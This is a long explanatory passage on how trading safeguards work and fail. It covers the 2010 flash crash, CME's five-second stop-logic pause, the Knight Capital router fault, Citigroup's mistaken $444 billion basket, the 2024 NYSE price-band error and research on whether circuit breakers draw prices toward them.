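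In control theory terms, each of these programs could have had its own safe set, defined by its positions and orders, and stayed inside it all afternoon. None of those sets included the state of the market as a whole. Combining the programs' guarantees does not make the market safe, because a rule that limits a high-frequency trader to 3,000 contracts keeps that trader safe by making it sell the next contract to someone else. If all the traders follow such a rule at the same time, they need a buyer outside the group, and no program's specification can guarantee that one exists.

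A better specification for the sell program might still have helped. A minimum price would have made it stop as the market fell, and a maximum number of contracts per minute would have kept its sales from rising with total volume. The company had used programs that took account of price and time in its earlier sale. These limits would have made the program less dangerous to other traders, and the company could have set them without knowing how those traders behave. They would also have left Waddell & Reed holding shares it wanted to protect, perhaps while the market kept falling.

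### Why five seconds could be enough

A system called stop logic triggered CME's pause. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011), the system is meant to prevent a chain of stop-loss orders in which each sale sets off the next. When it detects that such orders would push the price outside the range in which the exchange lets trades stand, it stops matching orders, though traders can still enter, change or cancel them.

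Had trading continued through the five-second pause at the rate of the preceding 14 seconds, high-frequency traders would have traded nearly 10,000 more E-mini contracts. The buy orders left in the book amounted to well under a second's worth of trading, so new ones would have disappeared almost as soon as they arrived. The pause allowed them to accumulate. The staffs found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased in those five seconds.

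The pause can't have worked by slowing the mutual fund's program. The program based its sales on a minute's volume, and if trading would otherwise have been even, the five-second pause removed only about 8 percent of that. The program sped up after the pause, selling its last 40,000 contracts in roughly six minutes while the price was rising, compared with about 35,000 in the 13 minutes before. The same rule that had helped to drive the price down did no visible harm once there were enough buyers. In terms of the toy model, contracts were probably reaching people who wanted to keep them, and m had fallen.

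In a statement the day after the report, CME Group (2010), the exchange's parent company, claimed that the pause let traders supply the liquidity that led to the rally. The timing is consistent with this, but CME was defending its own safeguards. Stop logic is also designed to trigger when the price is falling unusually fast, which is when a rebound is likely anyway if the fall was excessive. One episode is not enough to tell whether the pause caused the rally. It does support the more limited conclusion that a halt can be short if the problem is that orders are disappearing faster than new ones can arrive, although five seconds would not help an investor who needs to find out whether a bank has failed.

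### When firms pause on their own

The crash in individual shares continued despite the E-mini's recovery. Many firms that normally supplied liquidity in those shares had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved beyond a set threshold, so that staff could check what was happening. The sudden fall in the futures market and SPY triggered these pauses at about 2:45.

Stopping is a sensible precaution for a single firm, but its effect on everyone else was the opposite of CME's pause. An exchange that stops matching orders holds back buyers and sellers alike and leaves the waiting orders in place, whereas a market maker that stops trading withdraws its bids while others continue to sell. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 500 shares near $40, and all stop automatically after a 5 percent fall. The first fall of that size removes bids for 5,000 shares at once, leaving the next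 seller without a buyer near $40.

The staffs interviewed many of these firms about what they did next. Some feared the prices on their screens were errors, or that their systems could not cope with almost ten times the normal volume. Others worried that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades. A firm that buys a share at $20 and sells it at $25 has made $5, but if the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own and must buy another, perhaps at $40. Several firms thought prices falling everywhere at once might mean a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some widened the gap between their bids and offers or offered to trade fewer shares. A significant number withdrew from the market entirely, and some of those that went back to trading by hand could follow only a few stocks.

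Demand also fell on 6 May because some firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves began sending most of those orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few remaining bids. Many of these were stop-loss orders that the falling prices had triggered.

When a share's price moved too far too fast, the NYSE briefly suspended automatic matching in that share and let people on the trading floor look for buyers or sellers. These slowdowns had become much more frequent than usual from about 1 p.m. Other venues, however, kept trading the same shares at full speed. American rules generally prevented a venue from trading at a worse price than another venue was offering, but the rules protected only prices that were available automatically, so other venues could trade past the NYSE's slower quotes. An impatient seller could go to a venue with fewer buyers and get a much worse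 price.

CME did not have this problem with the E-mini because no other exchange traded it. Traders could still sell SPY during the five-second pause, but they could not trade the same contract elsewhere. The NYSE's rule also worked as designed on the NYSE, but investors cared about the price they would get wherever their orders ended up, and the rule did not control that.

### A penny a share

To keep the market liquid, a rule required market makers to quote a bid and an offer even when they did not want to trade. They complied with stub quotes, which are prices at which they never expected to do business, such as a bid of a penny or an offer of $100,000. In stocks where no serious quotes remained, market orders traded against these stub quotes, so some investors sold at a penny a share and others bought at $100,000. The price bands introduced later make such trades impossible while the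 bands are in force.

About 2 billion shares, worth more than $56 billion, traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and ETFs, were at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all of these trades. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00, and the main indexes ended the day down about 3 percent.

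The 60 percent line was set after the crash, and it left some investors with large losses. If a share was worth $50 at 2:40, an investor who sold it at $20 got it back, but one who sold it at $21 did not, even though its price may have recovered within minutes. Anyone considering buying at these prices also had to guess where the line would be. CME Group responded by asking for uniform rules, set in advance, for when exchanges cancel or adjust mistaken trades. With such rules, buyers in the next crash would know which purchases would stand, so they would have one less reason to stay away.

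### What caused the crash

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the official account from the start. CME Group made the most specific objection, pointing out that the sale made up only 1.3 percent of the E-mini contracts traded that day and less than 5 percent of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. More than half of the sale took place while the price was rising. CME Group added that the seller had a legitimate reason to hedge and that other traders could not have known the size of the whole order.

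The 5 percent figure understates the program's effect because it compares the program's sales with all sales, including those in which high-frequency traders passed contracts to each other. The toy model suggests how this happens. With m at 10, the program's own sales are 9 percent of a steady volume, yet 90 percent of the volume comes from contracts that it sold. A fairer comparison is with the net selling by longer-term investors, of which the program accounted for roughly two-fifths between 2:32 and 2:45. Without its 35,000 contracts, these investors would have bought slightly more than they sold if everyone else had acted the same way, which they might not have.

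The other part of the objection is stronger. The program sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall, so selling at 9 percent of volume cannot be enough to cause a crash. The market also had to be short of buyers already. Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the flash crash with other price collapses that followed large sales, such as the fall in January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale was secretly selling billions of euros in futures that a rogue trader had bought. These comparisons make it more plausible that one seller can move a whole market, but they include only crashes with a known large seller, so they don't show how often such sales pass without incident. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, read the staffs' findings as showing that there was "no one culprit", and listed the nervous market and vanishing buyers before the sell program.

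#### High-frequency traders

The most detailed evidence on high-frequency traders comes from records that identify the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used these records for 6 May and the three days before. A 2014 revision concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by "demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". They did this by trading at once with orders already in the book, before slower traders could reach them. For example, if only a few buy orders remain at the best price, a fast trader can sell to those buyers just before the price drops and leave slower sellers with the lower price.

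In the version that later appeared in the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report that the most active of these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This is evidence against their having panicked or their programs having malfunctioned. It also suggests that watching individual programs for unusual behavior may not prevent such crashes. The same behavior had been harmless on the three previous days, when market conditions were different.

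#### Separate trading venues

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on the connections between markets. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller of E-mini contracts with buyers in other markets. For example, an arbitrageur can buy the E-mini from the seller and sell SPY to someone who wants it. When arbitrage breaks down, the seller has to rely on buyers in the E-mini alone, which can be extremely expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and one of them later wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause of the crash was still not understood.

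The staff report's account suggests that arbitrage contributed to the crash by carrying the selling from futures to shares, while Menkveld and Yueshen's suggests that a lack of arbitrage contributed. Both can be true, because arbitrage spreads a large sale across several markets. This pushes prices down in places where nobody was selling before, but reduces the fall in the market where the sale began. The staff report also suggests that by the last seconds before the pause, prices were moving too fast for arbitrageurs to keep up.

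The fragmentation of trading across venues also seems to have mattered in individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs). In a summary of research on ETFs and the crash, the CFA Institute reports that measures of fragmentation help explain which prices moved most. The NYSE's slow mode could have produced this effect, but the statistical relationship does not show that it was the main mechanism.

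#### The spoofing case

In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the E-mini market on 6 May 2010 and other days by spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Large sell orders slightly above the current price make it look as if many people want to sell, so other traders lower their prices and the spoofer can buy at a lower price. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

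Sarao's guilty plea does not establish that he caused the crash. Unfilled sell orders do not use up buy orders, so his could have affected the market only by discouraging buyers or encouraging other sellers. He used similar methods on other days when no crash followed, and the 2010 report explains the main sequence of events without him. His orders may have made an already fragile market somewhat more fragile, but they seem unlikely to have been the main cause.

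The case reveals a weakness in the order book data that everybody relied on. Many programs treat the order book as a measurement of how much people want to buy and sell, but some of the orders may be false, and the programs have no sure way to recognize them. Errors in this measurement can therefore come from someone who profits from them, rather than from a faulty sensor, as is usual in engineering.

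Each explanation points to a different remedy. If the sell program was the main problem, a price limit on large automated orders would help. If fragmentation was the main problem, all venues need to pause together. Rules against spoofing help only to the extent that false orders mattered. Regulators pursued several of these remedies, but nobody can work out from the events of 6 May alone how much protection each provides.

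### Flash crashes in simulation

Nobody can rerun a real crash with one cause removed, so researchers also study flash crashes in artificial markets called agent-based models, like the one Mizuta and Yagi used to compare price limits with halts. Several of these models produce flash crashes, but the causes differ depending on what the trading programs are allowed to do.

*Rock around the Clock* (2014) models a market with slow and fast traders. Slow traders act at regular times and switch between trading on what they think the asset is worth and following recent price movements. Fast traders act when the price has moved enough, and they trade in the direction they expect it to go. Flash crashes appear when the fast traders leave a wide gap between the best bid and offer and then all sell at once. When fast traders cancel orders more often, crashes are more common but shorter. Cancelling an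 order removes liquidity during the fall but may also clear the way for new prices during the recovery, so it shouldn't be treated as simply good or bad.

The model produces a flash crash without a mutual fund selling 75,000 contracts, but only if fast traders bet on the direction of the price. The staffs described the high-frequency traders of 6 May differently, as trading a great deal while keeping their holdings small. The model therefore shows that high-frequency trading can cause a flash crash, but not that it caused the one in 2010.

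*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) stays closer to the actual event. It rebuilds an earlier simulation whose groups of traders match the behavior that Kirilenko and colleagues found in the E-mini records. The new version gives a larger role to distressed sellers, who must sell at any price, and links them to investment funds forced to sell. It can therefore be used to study how a crash in one asset leads to losses and further sales in another.

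The model achieves this realism by assuming much of what it might have been expected to explain. It includes the distressed seller from the start, and the other traders have what the paper calls "minimal intelligence" and follow simple rules based on that day's records. Each of these other traders trades only one asset. In the model, a crash can spread through funds that own several assets, but no trader buys the E-mini and sells SPY at the same time, which was one of the main ways the fall spread on 6 May.

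*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) presents a mathematical model in which each trader decides how to trade a single asset based on its own preferences, beliefs and observations. Some traders have the wrong model of the market, and their errors can lead to small, brief crashes. These crashes can happen with high or low trading volume, and some of the traders' actions may become partly synchronized. The traders may not know that a crash is coming, even immediately before it starts. The toy model illustrates the same problem with testing a program on recorded data. A market model that omits the effect of a trader's own trades can fit well until those trades start to matter.

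*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) studies how liquidity crises can arise within a market when traders use borrowed money and prices are only weakly tied to the asset's value. The toy model can produce a crash without either condition, and *Rock around the Clock* can produce one without a distressed seller. Because several different mechanisms can cause a sharp fall and a quick recovery, a simulation that reproduces the path of prices on 6 May does not identify the cause.

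These models are also of limited use for designing a halt. Simple traders with fixed rules, such as Mizuta and Yagi's, behave the same way whether or not a halt is near. A simulated pause can show what happens when orders have time to accumulate, but not whether real traders would send more orders or would have withdrawn earlier because they expected the pause. To find that out, a researcher has to give the simulated traders an incentive to respond to the rule.

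## Knight Capital and other failures inside the controls

Every program in the flash crash could have been working as its owner intended, but the Knight Capital failure involved a faulty system. Knight was a brokerage firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012, its system traded more than 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million.

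The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault step by step. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### How the old code came back

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges and other venues. A router like this has to count the shares already bought so that it stops sending orders once a customer who wants 1,000 shares has them.

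SMARS, Knight's order router, contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, where it no longer worked for Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg, which would now send orders endlessly if switched on.

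In the summer of 2012, Knight was preparing for a new NYSE program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated that function. The flag marked an order for the NYSE program on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on any server with the old code.

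Knight had eight such servers. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Each of these steps was harmless without the others. Power Peg's missing counter didn't matter while the program stayed off, and reusing the flag would have been harmless if all eight servers had run the same code. If Knight had given the new program its own flag, the forgotten server would probably just have failed to handle the new orders properly.

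### Forty-five minutes

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when flagged orders for early trading caused one of Knight's systems to email a group of staff about an error in SMARS, described as "Power Peg disabled". The group received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

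When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, each flagged order set off a stream of smaller orders that continued after the customer's order had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information. Over the 45 minutes, the 212 orders produced more than 4 million trades, averaging about 100 shares each. That is almost 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 per second.

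Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so flagged orders activated it there too. Engineers often go back to the previous version when new software fails, but this is safe only if the previous version is safe under present conditions. Knight's old code had been safe only because no orders carried the flag.

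Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause of the malfunction. The SEC criticized Knight for not giving its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, staff have to weigh a problem they don't yet understand against the certainty of interrupting customers' business, and they might understandably keep looking for the cause first.

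Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 percent. In 37 of those stocks, it accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10 percent.

### How quickly a limit would have acted

By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and would have to buy them later. Together these positions came to $6.65 billion and had grown by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic limit of $100 million would have blocked further orders after about 40 seconds.

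The actual growth was probably slower at first, since the attempted fix later made the fault worse. But even at a quarter of the average rate, the limit would have triggered in less than three minutes.

Knight had a much lower limit, $2 million, on the 33 Account, which held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. At the average rate, the account would have passed this limit in less than a second. The orders continued because Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent them.

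Enforcement depended on people watching PMON, a monitoring tool that displayed positions after the trades had taken place. PMON did not show the limits or raise an alert when a position exceeded one, so the person watching had to know the limits already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the opening, but they could not quickly work out where the positions came from because the 33 Account held positions from several sources.

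In control theory terms, Knight had a safe set and a slow measurement of the state, but no control that acted on the measurement. The firm knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits and losses went outside set limits.

The cost of relying on people can be put in a formula. If a position grows at a rate r, and it takes a time d to notice that the position has passed a limit L and to stop the orders, then the position reaches

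L + r·d

If r is $148 million a minute and the delay is one second, a $100 million limit lets the position reach about $102 million. With a delay of ten minutes, the position reaches $1.58 billion, and lowering the limit to $2 million only reduces that to $1.48 billion. To guarantee a maximum position, a firm also needs an upper bound on r, which it can set by capping how many orders a program may send per second and how large each may be.

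Checks on individual orders would have caught little, since the orders were small. Knight had a rule that kept prices within 9.5 percent of the best market price, but it did not cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. The SEC suggested the simpler check of comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An order for 500 shares should never lead to purchases of 50,000. A firm can enforce this rule without knowing anything about the market or which piece of software is at fault.

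### Why stopping was not enough

When the router stopped sending orders, Knight still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. The long and short positions nearly balanced, so a 1 percent move in the whole market would have changed their combined value by only about $3.5 million. The larger risk came from individual stocks. Where Knight's purchases had raised prices or its sales had lowered them, those prices were likely to move back while Knight closed its positions. An average move of 7 percent against those positions would have lost Knight about $465 million, close to its actual loss. This is only an illustration, since part of the loss may have come from the trades in the first 45 minutes.

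A firm can be solvent on paper while holding positions it cannot afford to close, like an object that has not yet hit a wall but is moving too fast to stop. Suppose a firm has $300 million to absorb losses, and closing its positions costs 7 percent of their value. It can survive unwanted positions of up to about $4.3 billion. If they grow at Knight's average rate, they reach that limit after 29 minutes. A kill switch that works perfectly would save the firm if used after 10 minutes, but not after 40.

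So a position limit has to reflect what the positions would cost to close, and take effect well before the firm runs out of money. A mode that blocks orders that would increase a position, but allows orders that would reduce it, also helps. That mode needs a working router, and Knight's router was faulty, so the firm would have needed a separate, tested way to trade.

### The market access rule and its certificate

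The SEC had already adopted a rule meant to prevent this kind of event. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, dates from November 2010, six months after the flash crash, and applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also catch mistaken orders, including duplicates, either one at a time or over a short period.

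The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", which sets a standard of care for the broker but does not guarantee any outcome. Brokers must also keep a written description of their controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance, but it still found the certificate defective.

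The larger problem was that Knight, according to the SEC, had been breaking the rule since July 2011 at the latest, so even a correctly worded certificate would have been false. Before signing, the chief executive received a report with similar statements from eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight complied. Their statements made more people responsible for the claim without testing whether it was true.

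Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They had not asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or considered that PMON could not block an order. Without a list of the ways the system could fail, they could not use the inventory to find missing controls. Employees disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or just to confirm that they existed. The written description left out important trading desks, one of which did not appear until July 2012.

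Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally kept using test data to produce live quotes after a weekend test and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a checklist item, but did not review whether its other systems had enough protection against mistaken orders.

Requiring an executive's signature may still be useful, because it gives a senior person a reason to ask questions and makes it harder to deny responsibility later. But the signature is no more reliable than the review behind it, and the system it covers may change the next day. Knight installed the faulty update four months after the certificate. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule and required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

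### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Citigroup's London brokerage had many more working controls on 2 May 2022, when a trader tried to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order system had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

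The trader did check the size of the basket, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see, which falsely confirmed the size. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, and the trader might have looked at them if the field had been blank.

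| Stage | What happened | Value of orders remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created | The trader entered the amount in the wrong field | $444 billion |
| Order system | Limits on individual orders cancelled 58 of them | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading system | The system rejected 7 orders because of missing data or closed markets | $189 billion |
| Trading | Four automatic controls suspended 242 orders | $24.6 billion |
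| After about 14 minutes | The trader cancelled everything, with $1.4 billion sold | None |

The order system had hard blocks and soft blocks, and a trader could override only the soft ones. The basket set off 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. One button overrode all the soft blocks, and the trader could press it without scrolling down. A soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million triggered correctly, but its message did not give the basket's value because the market data was missing. The loss of one feed had weakened both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up. The trader then clicked "OK" on the next window, which did show the correct remaining total of about $196 billion.

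The hard blocks limited each order in the basket to $2 billion and 200 million shares. Across 349 orders, the dollar limit would have allowed a total of $698 billion. In 2013, Citigroup had introduced a hard block on the value of a whole basket at its New York desk, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had no such block. The FCA concluded that the New York limit would have cancelled the entire basket.

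Citigroup's selling algorithm worked as the firm expected. It spread each order over the rest of the day, which gave people time to react. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders. Like the point thresholds of the early American circuit breakers, the setting had been reasonable when it was chosen but stayed in force after conditions changed.

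#### Fourteen minutes to notice

Within about six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for them had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader sent the basket, because of planned leave. That desk was soon busy answering clients who asked why European markets were falling. It called other trading desks and checked the newswires for a cause, but did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders. A second monitoring team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

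The trader was the first to notice, at 9:07, when a risk screen that should have shown a long position of about $1 billion instead showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. Finding the mistake and cancelling the orders took another three and a half minutes and several attempts. By then the algorithm had sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute, not far below the rate at which Knight's positions grew.

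The controls stopped more than 99 percent of the mistaken basket, but the remaining $1.4 billion was 24 times the intended sale. An index of continental European shares fell just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the fall, though the timing makes it likely that they contributed. Citigroup lost $48 million.

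Within two weeks, the firm had added a $4 billion hard block for whole baskets in London, cut the limit for individual orders to $250 million and restored the price threshold to 5 percent. The FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined it another £33.88 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists its rule on algorithmic trading among those the firm breached.

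### A price band built on bad data

Knight's exposure limit did not trigger, and Citigroup lacked the limit it needed most. On 3 June 2024, a limit on American exchanges triggered based on the wrong prices.

Two central data processors, rather than the exchanges, calculate the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) bands and send them out, according to the LULD Operating Committee. The same processors combine quotes and trades from all the exchanges. Every exchange therefore gets the same band for a share, but an error at one processor reaches every exchange at once.

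The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which oversees the processor for NYSE-listed shares, reported a problem with the bands between 9:30 and 10:27 that morning. It said the problem "may have been related to a new software release" (quoted in The Stack, 2024) and switched to a backup data centre still running the previous version. Returning to the old software appears to have fixed the problem, whereas at Knight it had spread the fault.

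A wrong band can interrupt trading in a share that is trading normally. Suppose a share trades at $50 but the processor uses a reference price of $40. The band then runs from $38 to $42. Buyers willing to pay $50 can bid no more than $42, and nobody will sell at that price. The best bid stays at the upper edge of the band, so the exchange pauses trading, as the rule requires. According to Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* (2024), the NYSE reported that the faulty bands had triggered halts in up to 40 securities.

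A wrong price band can also let through trades it should block. Fortune (2024) reported that Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares were trading at about $622,000 when, at around 9:50, roughly a dozen trades went through at $185.10. A correct band extending even 10 percent below the market price would have blocked any trade under about $560,000.

The bands may not be the whole explanation. In Markets Media's *NYSE Equities* (2024), trader Joe Saluzzi pointed out that a sale at $185 should first have used up all the higher bids in the order book. A missing limit allows such a trade but does not cause it. According to Bangkok Post's *NYSE fixes issue that showed 99% drops, triggered trading halts*, the CTA was changing the software that decides which opening prices the data feed displays. This change could plausibly have affected the bands, because the first reference price of the day is normally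 the opening price, but it does not explain where the $185 orders came from.

Each Class A share can be exchanged for 1,500 Class B shares, and Pringle (2024), in *Traders who scooped up Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway shares*, reported that the fault did not affect the Class B shares. Multiplying their price by 1,500 would have provided an independent check and shown at once that $185 was wrong. Few shares have such a close substitute, but a processor could compare any new reference price with the previous close and ask for confirmation if the two differ by 99 percent. A real collapse would also fail this check, so someone has to decide how long to wait for confirmation.

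#### The halt and the reopening

The NYSE halted the Class A shares and cancelled the trades at and near $185. It then had to work out which of the morning's other halts had resulted from wrong bands. James Angel, a finance professor, asked how an exchange could cancel a halt after the event. An exchange can reverse a mistaken trade by returning the money and the shares, but it cannot restore an investor's lost chance to sell during an hour-long halt.

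The halt also caused a problem. News of the $185 price circulated on social media, and some investors placed market orders to buy during the halt, presumably hoping to pay about that much. According to Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024), trading resumed at about 11:36 at $648,000, and the price reached almost $742,000 within 98 seconds. Many of the waiting orders executed as the price rose, some at the peak. In a letter to the SEC, Interactive Brokers (2024) wrote that the price then dropped by more than $100,000 in a single step and the shares closed at $631,110. The exchanges decided they had no authority to review these trades as clear errors.

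Interactive Brokers took over many of its clients' trades and lost about $48 million. It blames the NYSE for reopening without dealing with the imbalance between buyers and sellers, and it sought compensation, which the NYSE refused. But the firm had accepted its clients' market orders for a share that normally cost over $600,000. A broker that checked those orders against the clients' cash at the previous day's price would probably have rejected many of them.

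During the flash crash, a five-second trading pause in the E-mini let useful orders build up. Orders also built up during the Berkshire halt, but many came from people acting on a false price. Whether a halted market is in a safe state therefore depends on what traders believe while they wait, and an exchange that has published a wrong price may need to correct traders' beliefs before it reopens.

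### What a test of one component can find

A component breaks its specification if it misbehaves even when everything around it is as its designers assumed, as Power Peg did after 2005. A test with a single order for 100 shares would have shown that it kept buying after the hundredth share. Engineers can find such a fault by testing the component alone and remove it by repairing the component.

No such test would have been enough at Citigroup. The limits on individual orders blocked what they were set to block, the trader overrode the soft warnings, as the system allowed, and the algorithm sold what it received. Even the price of −1 may have been what the programmers intended, since specifications often don't cover missing data properly. Only sending an absurdly large basket through the whole chain would have revealed the gap. Citigroup could have run that test itself, without modeling other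 traders' behavior, because the entire chain was inside the firm.

The feedback loop in the flash crash involved trading programs at many firms, and no firm could have tested all the others' programs. Finding the loop in advance would have required a realistic model of how the programs respond to one another.

This difference affects what a remedy can achieve. A firm-wide exposure limit would have stopped Knight within minutes, whatever the cause of the fault, because the firm never meant to hold those positions. The same kind of limit would probably have let Waddell & Reed's 2010 order through, because the company intended that sale and would have set its limit high enough to allow it.

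## Whether traders speed up when a halt is near

A market halt can work as designed and still do harm if traders anticipate it and change their behavior. An invariance guarantee assumes that a limit leaves their behavior unchanged. In finance, the best-known objection to this assumption is the magnet effect, the hypothesis that a nearby limit makes traders hurry, which moves the price toward the limit.

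### The argument for a magnet effect

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in the *Journal of Finance* in 1994 that traders speed up when a halt is near. Jian, Zhu and colleagues summarize his model in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. The model has two trading periods and a group of traders who need to trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value, such as raising cash. Without a circuit breaker, these traders split their orders between the two periods. If there is a breaker and the price is near its threshold, they move more of their trading to the first period because they may not be able to trade in the second. This makes the price more variable and the halt more likely.

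The argument has four premises. Traders must know roughly where the threshold is. Being unable to trade must be worse for them than trading too early. Most of those who hurry must be on the same side of the market, since equal numbers of hurried buyers and sellers would largely cancel out. Their orders must also be large enough to move the price.

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose an investor wants to sell shares while the market is just above the level that triggers a halt. Rushing costs 0.3 percent of the shares' value because a rushed order gets a worse price. Being stuck in a halt costs 1 percent on average. If other investors wait, the chance of a halt is 10 percent, so waiting costs an average of 0.1 percent and this investor should wait too. If the others rush, their sales raise the chance of a halt to 60 percent, so waiting costs an average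 of 0.6 percent and this investor should rush too. Investors in the same market may therefore all wait or all rush, depending on what they expect of one another. But if being stuck costs only 0.4 percent, perhaps because the halt is shorter, waiting costs at most 0.24 percent on average, so nobody has a reason to rush.

In 1991, Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued that when traders lack information, a halt can give them more of it and so help shares reach the people who value them most. They called the risk that an order executes at a price the trader did not expect "transactional risk". In a crash, someone who thinks a share is worth $95 may not buy even when it is trading at $90, because a market order could execute at $100. If trading stops and restarts with an auction, that buyer can name a price and wait.

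Subrahmanyam's argument concerns traders who need to sell and fear the halt, while Greenwald and Stein's concerns buyers who would welcome it. Both groups can be present in the same market, so we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

### A model of what investors will hold

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive a magnet effect from investors' choices about how much stock to own. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explains the mechanism in a simple form. Its model has two groups of investors and a stock that makes a single payment at the end of the day. Both groups see the same news but disagree about how fast the expected payment will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock than they could with their own wealth. If the price falls by a set percentage from the opening, the market closes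 for the rest of the day.

While the market is open, optimists can sell some stock whenever bad news makes their debt risky. Once it closes, they can't, and they might end the day owing more than their stock is worth. The investors in the model avoid any risk of ruin, so the optimists will hold no borrowed money when the market closes. But if the optimists don't borrow, the pessimists have nobody to lend to and must put all their own wealth into stock, which they will do only at a price they find attractive.

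For example, suppose optimists think the stock is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. Without a breaker, the price is an average of the two, weighted by each group's wealth. If optimists have 90 percent of the wealth, the stock trades at $99, but it has to fall to $90 at the moment trading halts. If each group has half the wealth, it falls only from $95 to $90. So the breaker lowers the price more when pessimists have less of the wealth.

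As the price nears the threshold, optimists cut their debt in anticipation of a halt, and the price moves gradually from the average valuation toward the pessimists' valuation. Bad news then lowers the price both by reducing the expected payment and by making a halt more likely. This makes the price more volatile near the threshold, which in turn raises the chance of a halt.

The chance of a halt always rises as the price nears the threshold, so a rising chance alone does not show a magnet effect. The table shows this for a price that moves at random, without a trend. For such a price, the chance of touching a threshold within the next hour is twice the chance of ending the hour below it. The second column assumes that hourly moves have a standard deviation of 1 percent, and the third assumes that the breaker has raised it to 1.5 percent.

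| Distance to the threshold | Chance of a halt within the hour, normal volatility | Chance with volatility raised by half | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
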